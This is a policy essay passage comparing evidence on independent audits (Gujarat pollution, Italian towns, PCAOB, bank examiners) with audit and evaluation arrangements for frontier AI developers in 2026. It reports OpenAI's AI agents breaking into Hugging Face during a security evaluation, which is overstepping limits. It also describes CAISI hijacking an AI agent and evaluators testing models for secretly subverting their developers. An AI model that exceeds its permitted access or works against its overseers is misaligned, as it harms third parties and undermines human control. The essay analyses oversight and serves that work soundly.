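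Auditors under the old rules also tended to choose false numbers just under the limit. For soot and dust, 73 percent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The new rules reduced the auditors' share to 39 percent, but the back-checks at those factories found only 14 percent, so some auditors were probably still misreporting their results.

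In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories assigned to it than at the factories that had hired it. This suggests that the difference didn't arise just because more honest auditors volunteered for the new scheme.

Factories also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) For one common water pollutant, a drop of that size would be a little over a fifth of the average reading. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest factories cleaned up most, which fits how the regulator punishes. It issued a closure warning or cut the power in over 70 percent of cases where it found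 pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, since those factories had a record of violations. About 30 percent of factories in each group also filed no audit report in a given year, often without punishment.

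### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced the four parts together and say they cannot separate the effects of each. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the money or share it with the factory. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some back-checks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for sampling. I find this argument persuasive as economics, but the trial did not test it.

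When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, at the start of the second year, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old rules then reported more accurately at such factories, apparently because they realised they could be back-checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is only suggestive.

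The trial also did not vary the scope of the audits. Auditors had to measure the same list of pollutants under both sets of rules, so the trial did not test what happens when a company may leave its dirtiest chimney out of the audit. A company makes roughly that choice when it decides which systems a SOC 2 report will cover.

### Mayors who can no longer choose their auditor

Italy made a simpler change on a larger scale. Its towns used to choose the professional auditors who review their accounts. A 2011 law replaced this with a public computer draw from a regional list. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, mostly between late 2012 and 2015, and mayors could not influence the date. The town still pays the auditor, so Italy's change comes closer than Gujarat's to separating the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays.

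Before the reform, 57 percent of auditors won a second term, 31 percent lived in the town they audited, and 7 percent shared a surname with a local politician, according to Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*. Afterwards, all three figures were about 1 percent or lower. She compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched, and found that the new auditors led towns to repay 9 percent more debt and raised their net budget surpluses by 8 percent. The towns collected over 20 percent more property tax, largely by taxing buildings that had escaped it, and did not cut spending. The effects were larger in towns where the old system looked most open to abuse, such as those where the auditor had been a local resident.

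Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and towns met more of the official criteria for financial distress. They think the new auditors made towns stop presenting their accounts as better than they were. They tested this with Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of naturally occurring numbers (about 30 percent begin with a 1) that invented figures often don't follow. They found no change in the country as a whole, but the figures looked less manipulated in central and southern Italy. The accounts also worsened mainly in the south.

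These results are hard to reconcile. The two papers define the surplus differently, and Barone and colleagues include towns in Italy's autonomous regions in their comparison group. Vannutelli excludes those towns because their regions set their own fiscal rules. Her comparison seems safer to me, but the disagreement is a reason to be careful about judging auditors by the results they report. A stricter auditor can make the accounts look worse by correcting them, or better by getting the town to manage its money properly. Both effects appeared in Gujarat, where reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, and the researchers could separate them only because they measured the pollution themselves.

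Besides taking the choice of auditor away from mayors, the Italian draw ended the hope of reappointment and brought in thousands of new auditors. The effects were stronger where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, and where the previous auditor had still been in a first term and had a reason to please the mayor. Distance may have a drawback, though. In another version of the paper, Vannutelli reports that the effects also grew with the auditor's expertise, and suggests that a government may have to trade independence against knowledge. Part of the reform ended in December 2019, when the large towns regained the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

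### Does it help to inspect the auditors?

Companies listed in the United States still choose and pay their auditors, so studies of the PCAOB examine the effect of inspecting auditors rather than of changing who appoints them. That effect is hard to study within the United States because every auditor of a listed company came under the PCAOB, and Congress changed much else about corporate reporting in the same law.

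Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, looked at foreign companies listed in the United States because some governments, such as China's, had kept the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in their countries. After allowing for the companies' economic circumstances, he found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of managed earnings. The pattern held in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so PCAOB inspection seems to add something even where a local regulator exists.

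He rightly calls this an association, because countries that shut out American inspectors may also differ from the others in their courts, their accounting profession or the sort of company that seeks an American listing. An audit report with more warnings is also not always more accurate, since an auditor who fears inspection might add them for self-protection.

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) studies American companies, which came under the new oversight at different times depending on the end of their financial year, their auditor and the order in which the PCAOB rolled out its inspections. Once a company came under oversight, investors reacted more strongly to its earnings news and traded more in response to its annual reports. A bigger rise in the share price after a company announces a surprisingly good year suggests that investors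 trust the number more. The staggered timing makes it less likely that a general change in the market explains the result. But the study measures investors' trust, and they could be trusting the accounts more than they should.

Later work is consistent with this. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites two studies, by Aobdia and Shroff (2017) and He and colleagues (2021), that found greater investor confidence where the PCAOB inspected foreign auditors.

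*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that under the old system of peer review, audit firms gained or lost clients depending on what their reviewers wrote. It found no such response to the PCAOB's reports, which leave out an overall rating and, at first, the criticisms of quality control. Inspection may have improved audits while giving clients less information about which firm to hire.

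### More examiners, fewer examiners

Bank examiners already come from public authorities, so researchers mostly compare banks that get more examination with banks that get less. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. A bank that counts as large in one district may be mid-sized in another, so the study could compare similar banks that received different amounts of attention. Those that received more held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The study could match banks only on observable characteristics, so a hidden difference between them could still explain the findings.

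Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, examined a sudden loss of supervisors. In 1983, the office that oversaw savings institutions in Texas and neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not follow. Savings institutions in the district then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The institutions' condition did not prompt the move, which makes this better evidence of cause and effect. But the timing was unusual, because the government had just loosened the rules on what savings institutions could invest in, and Texas was heading for an oil and property bust that the researchers had to allow for.

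The results also depend on which public authority sends the examiner. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared the two groups' ratings and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, although both used the same scale on the same banks. The paper attributes this partly to state agencies' greater concern for the local economy.

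Extra inspections do not always reduce pollution. Alongside the audit trial, the Gujarat team ran a second experiment in which retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, from two to four a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report for the trial's funder. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggested that too many steps separated an inspection from any punishment. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners faced a similar problem.

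*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the final analysis by the same four researchers, adds another reason. The extra inspections went to factories at random, whereas the regulator aimed its ordinary inspections at the factories it suspected of the worst pollution. The paper estimates that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a model of how the regulator chooses factories, so it is less certain than the experimental results. The estimate supports the PCAOB's practice of selecting most of the audits it inspects based on risk.

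### Who chooses, who pays, who sets the scope and who checks

People who call for "independent audits" often have several of these changes in mind at once, and the evidence for each is different.

The most direct evidence is about who chooses the auditor. When Italy replaced mayors' choice of auditor with a draw, the towns' finances changed, or at least their accounts did, even though the towns still paid the auditors. The draw also ended reappointment, so some of the effect may come from auditors no longer having a second term to lose. An AI developer's customers could not use this result to estimate how much the developer's security report would change if someone else picked the auditor.

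The effect of payment is harder to isolate, because the Gujarat experiment changed it together with everything else. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared credit ratings given to the same companies by an agency that the companies pay and an agency that investors pay. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment matters, but the companies were not assigned to agencies at random, and the two agencies may differ in other ways.

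The PCAOB studies provide direct evidence on checking the auditor's work, although they measure the effect of a whole inspection regime and not of any one procedure. The back-checks in Gujarat probably helped as well.

The evidence is weakest on who sets the scope, although that is the main difference between a bank examination and a SOC 2 report. None of these studies compares reviews scoped by the company with reviews scoped by an authority. The estimate of the regulator's discretion in Gujarat comes closest, but it concerns which factories to inspect, not which parts of a factory to inspect. The case for letting an outside body set the scope therefore rests mainly on the argument that even an honest auditor cannot report on a system outside the audit.

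The closest evidence on misconduct by leaders again comes from local government. Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen towns by public lottery and sent teams to trace how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption in a town by 8 percent, and found more legal action against corrupt mayors. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found that audited towns also employed fewer people to deliver the same services and hired more on merit, and that these changes lasted four to five years. Since mayors lead their towns, outside examination can reach misconduct at the top of an organisation. But these auditors traced public money through records, and federal police and prosecutors could act on what they found. None of the studies of companies measures whether executives ordered staff to bypass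 a control.

None of these studies measures information security either. In Gujarat, a second team could take another water sample ten days later and check whether the auditor's number was plausible. A few security claims can be rechecked in a similar way, such as the number of people with administrator rights on a system. But if an auditor reports that no executive bypassed the access rules last spring, a second auditor can check this only if the logs still exist and the executive could not have edited them.

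## How much of the scope do current AI laws and pledges leave to the developer?

Legislators and AI companies have had little evidence to help them decide who should set the scope of a review. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers. The European Commission can now demand information and test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, six companies promised outside auditors in an accord signed at the White House. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a time.

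Of the arrangements adopted by December 2026, only the European one lets a public authority pick the reviewer and set the scope without the developer's agreement.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer? | Who sets the scope? | What access is guaranteed? | Who receives the report? | What follows a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | The law, but partly through a plan the developer writes | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Developer; the state and public get redacted copies | State can seek a fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
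| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer, if it uses one | Developer | None | The laws require no audit report | Fines for breaking the law, none for a bad review |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Commission | Commission, within the Act | Documents, the model and its source code | Commission | Fines, or an order to fix or withdraw the model |
| AISI and CAISI testing | The government body | Both sides, by agreement | None by law | The government body and the developer | Nothing compulsory |
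| White House accord | Developer | Developer, within broad subjects | None specified | A committee of the developer's board | The committee should see that problems are fixed |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Not settled in public | Access like an employee's, by promise | Not settled in public | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Both sides, by agreement | Selected models, records and staff, by contract | OpenAI, then the public after any redactions | Nothing specified |

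### Illinois: an outside audit of the developer's own plan

Illinois adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first US law to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. The audits start in 2028, so there are no results yet.

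The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These conditions prevent the most blatant deals, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Italy removed that reason for town auditors by selecting them by random draw. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience. A developer would then have fewer lenient firms to choose from, but an auditor who lost a client would also have few other potential clients.

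The Illinois Act sets the scope of the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assess its internal controls, so a company can't limit the audit to one commercial product. But the developer's main duty under the Act is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for preventing catastrophes. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the framework must include the thresholds for calling a model dangerous and the measures that protect unreleased model weights (the files that hold a trained model). It must also address risks from the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

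The developer decides what to promise under each of these headings. One company might write that two people must approve every copy of the weights and that a log records each approval. An auditor could test that much as a SOC 2 auditor tests access grants. Another might promise "appropriate access controls", which is vague and therefore hard to break. The auditor could still criticise the second company's internal controls, but would have fewer specific commitments to test them against. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

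Illinois's arrangement has one advantage over the new rule for bank examiners. Under that rule, a bank that breaks its own security policy no longer receives a matter requiring attention (MRA) unless the lapse threatens its finances. In Illinois, a developer has a legal duty to follow its framework, so it breaks state law if an executive has staff skip a control the framework promises.

The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions are a sensible way to protect model weights, but they make it harder to compare one month's access records with the previous month's.

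The developer receives the full report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some idea of what had been redacted.

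Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the leading ones. A developer may also avoid the state's audit by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Illinois agency has designated as substantially equivalent, though no such federal audit requirement exists. Two federal legislators, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper mentions as a sign that independent audits are under consideration elsewhere.

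### California and New York: disclosure without a required reviewer

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the third parties, what they assess, and how much they may see. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a step from disclosure to verification.

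California's SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the catastrophic risks of that use, and the developer must regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state, but it conducts those assessments itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act in mind, applies its risk process to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI therefore has some say over which internal uses receive the full process, and no outside reviewer has to agree.

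California also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. Officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, but a report accusing one of them of wrongdoing does not go to that person. Few provisions in these arrangements address misconduct by company leaders so directly. However, the channel is for staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the login system may not qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

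New York is placing the office that oversees its AI law in the Department of Financial Services, which also examines state-chartered banks. The bank examiners' right to look into everything comes from banking law and doesn't automatically extend to AI companies. If the legislature ever wants AI companies examined, the office will have colleagues who know how to run an examination.

States can sue after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. An attorney general can also bring such a case under older laws, so the suit is not clear evidence that SB 53 works.

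Two other California bills deal with who reviews developers, though neither draft would require a frontier developer to undergo a review. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The designated organisation would set the standard, but the attorney general would have to approve its plan. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct, but it leaves the scope of each audit to whoever orders it.

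### What the European Commission may demand

The AI Act gives the Commission powers closer to an examiner's over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation the Act prescribes and any further information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts the Commission appoints. The provider must grant access to the model through an API or other technical means, and to the source code if the Commission asks for it.

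The Commission can use Article 92 to check compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and to investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or giving misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million, or 200 times the Illinois maximum. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for not complying.

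These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, too recently to judge how the Commission will use them. Unlike bank examinations, evaluations under the Act have no set timetable, so a model could go for years without one. Neither article provides for the office visits and staff interviews that bank examiners conduct. The Commission can ask for a document it knows or suspects to exist, but it can't interview engineers to learn which other documents to request.

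The Act partly covers internal models. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if they are not essential to a service for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. But under the same preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer and the Commission could therefore disagree about whether the Act covers a powerful model that never leaves the company. The Act covers insiders' access more clearly, because providers of models with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Commission can request records to check that they do.

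### Government testers who come by invitation

AISI and CAISI have technical staff who could probably find weaknesses that most private auditors would miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI received early access and also tested the released version. It found two security flaws that it at first thought an attacker could not exploit, then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

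A developer might not have thought to include that combination in its own tests. But OpenAI gave CAISI access under a voluntary agreement, and the work concerned a commercial product. CAISI had no right to extend the work to the company's training clusters or to ask who could access an unreleased model. Neither body can compel a developer to keep cooperating.

The US government extended this approach in June 2026, when the president ordered a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A review tied to public release is useful to people exposed to the model afterwards, but it may never cover a model that the developer keeps for its own staff.

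### An accord that leaves the auditor to the company

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its terms. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models and a team that checks those controls. It must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work, and it must have a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

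The accord's external assessment covers only the controls, monitoring and detection that the company has built. The accord names some subjects for these safeguards, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems, and it covers models during both training and deployment. But it does not specify tests or name auditors, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes, and it has no penalties or supervising agency. The companies are to work out standards among themselves, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor.

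Some commentators see that as a strength. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes companies' freedom to choose their auditor without government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business claims, could punish a company that breaks its public promise. National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete as the technology changes. That is a good reason for a legislature not to write the tests itself, but a weaker reason to let each company choose who runs them, given what happened in Gujarat when factories could no longer choose their auditors.

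The board committee is the most useful part of the accord for overseeing executives. A SOC 2 auditor who suspects fraud reports it to the company. Under the accord, an auditor who found that a chief executive had ordered engineers to switch off monitoring could at least tell independent directors. But the accord leaves the company to hire the auditor, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to do so. Directors also need some independence from the executives they oversee. At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

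### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Outside teams were testing OpenAI's models before the 2026 pledges. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving these teams early versions of models and letting them apply their own methods to a particular risk, such as deception or hacking. OpenAI coordinated which risks the teams covered.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader pledge on 12 September 2026. Six days later the company named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, talk directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

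None of the other arrangements describes a review this close to senior management. However, the tasks Anthropic lists for Faculty are narrower: evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and testing safeguards. Only the general description of embedded evaluation mentions tracking executives' decisions. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report, and that many details remain open.

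Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems to fail that test. It is less clear whether Accenture would violate the Illinois ban on financial interests, since two companies can share a business line without either owning part of the other.

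Anthropic was also negotiating with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that would use its own money. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

It is less clear how much control the companies keep over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications.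 It reserves the right to approve new firms' reports until the two sides have a working relationship. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge in September and spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

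- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, places six people inside OpenAI for four months. They examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run.
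- Transluce spends six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, is planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

These are substantial subjects, and the assessors get unreleased models and training records that a SOC 2 auditor would be unlikely to examine. Within its assigned run, METR can choose what to check, much as a nuclear inspector chooses which pumps to check. But OpenAI chose the run, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a check that thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

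The rules on talking to staff limit the review further. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, have private offices for such conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages may be the best record of what managers asked people to do.

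Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Readers may therefore know that a report has gaps but be unable to tell whether they matter.

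Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its worry about confidentiality is reasonable, since an assessor who has read one company's training code could later work for a rival. According to Reuters, measures under discussion with the companies include a ban on evaluators working inside two developers at once. This would address part of the problem without restricting what evaluators see at either developer.

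More access would not solve every problem for outside reviewers. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

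Employees may also have become more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. A few weeks before it announced the assessors, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. An outsider can't tell who is right, but employees who believe the researchers' account have a reason not to talk even to an approved assessor.

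### Internal models, privileged access and the people in charge

Several of these arrangements cover models used inside the company. They contain much less about people with privileged access, such as administrators who can copy model weights or turn off logging, and even less about the executives who can give those people orders.

| Arrangement | Internal model use | Privileged access | Decisions by senior executives |
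|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Partly, through the security of unreleased weights | Partly, through internal controls and the authority of senior safety staff |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | In company reports, without a required reviewer | In the company's framework | In the company's account of its governance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Probably, for the most capable models | Yes, through the duty to secure them | Only where they bear on compliance |
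| AISI and CAISI testing | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Not a normal subject of model tests |
| White House accord | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though directors receive the reports |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Yes, by promise | Not specified | Yes, by promise |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Yes, for selected models | Not in the published scopes | Not in the published scopes |

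Part of the reason is how legislators have defined the danger. The Illinois Act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. California and New York use much the same definition. If an executive personally directed a model's attack on a rival's computers, the attack would have human oversight, so it might not count even if it were very damaging. Using a model to spy on political opponents would not count either if nobody died and no property was damaged.

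Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar limit. Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. All four concern disobedient models, so a model that faithfully carried out an executive's improper order could satisfy them all.

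Suppose a vice-president tells an engineer to let him use an unreleased model without the usual logging. In Illinois, this would be a violation if the company's framework promises such logs. An auditor who tested the logs might notice the gap months later, but would then have to decide whether a single lapse was material enough to report. The European Commission could request the access records, but would need a reason to look. An auditor under the White House accord might find that monitoring had stopped working and report it to the board committee. An evaluator with an employee's access at Anthropic might hear about the incident from a colleague. At OpenAI, an engineer who was not on the approved list could approach Apollo's team, but the team would have to bring in OpenAI before discussing the matter properly.

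## Which examiner powers would work inside a frontier AI developer?

No public authority can inspect an AI developer as freely as a bank examiner can inspect a bank. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the research organisation GovAI, argues that governments should create one that can. This supervisor would need the power to obtain non-public information without first opening a formal investigation, and discretion over how to respond to what it finds. It would need both because access to information alone would not let it stop a growing danger, and orders given without enough information would be guesses.

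Wills would begin with a light requirement that developers send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. The supervisor could then ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and pass good safety practices from one company to another. If it found serious risks, it could delay a model's release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. It would also learn about a company's unannounced advances and how its own staff use AI. The legal basis would be a ban on some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Nuclear operators similarly consent to inspection when they take a licence.

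In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. It is too early to be sure that no other regulation would work, since the audits that Illinois requires don't start until 2028 and might be enough for some risks. Whether supervision would work depends on whether powers developed for examining loans and reactors can find problems at a company whose main assets are files.

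A supervisor could go further than Wills's basic proposal and give each developer its own team, which would follow the company all year. Developers now do most of their safety testing around a model's release, but the worst trouble may start months earlier, while the company is training the model or using it for research. A supervisor who came once a year could miss all of it. Companies also learn to prepare for reports and visits they can predict, and an outsider needs a long time to understand a large AI company's systems, habits and key people. The expense is bearable because only perhaps three to six US companies work at the frontier. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

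Finance is the better model for such teams, even though a nuclear accident looks more like an AI catastrophe. Nuclear resident inspectors work at the plant because they need to inspect physical equipment such as valves and pumps. A bank's risks lie mostly in its records and decisions, which supervisors can study from their own offices. The OCC keeps staff at large banks, but British supervisors mostly do not. An AI developer resembles a bank in this respect, so a permanent desk there seems largely unnecessary. The main exception is close study of a model's weights, which should happen on the premises because every extra copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft. A permanent desk would also let engineers raise concerns with examiners in person.

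### One account without logs

Suppose an AI developer logs every use of its unreleased models by its staff, including who used the model, when and for what. The chief executive approves an exception for one privileged account. The stated reason is that the account's user is helping with secret takeover talks, which the security staff who read the logs shouldn't learn about. An engineer turns off logging for that account and files the approval in the company's register of exceptions. The reason may be true, but from then on nobody can check what the user does with the model.

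The company's commissioned audit covers only the products it sells. The auditor asks for a list of privileged accounts on the systems that serve customers, picks 25 and finds all 25 in the logs. The exempt account is not on the list because it belongs to the research systems. The auditor gives a clean opinion, which is correct for the systems it covers. If the customer and research systems share a login system, the auditor might confirm that someone created the exempt account properly, but would have no reason to look for its usage logs.

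An examiner who sets the scope could ask for four records covering the whole company:

- every account that can use an unreleased model or change how the company logs its use
- every account that appears in the usage logs
- the register of exceptions for the past year
- the history of changes to the logging settings

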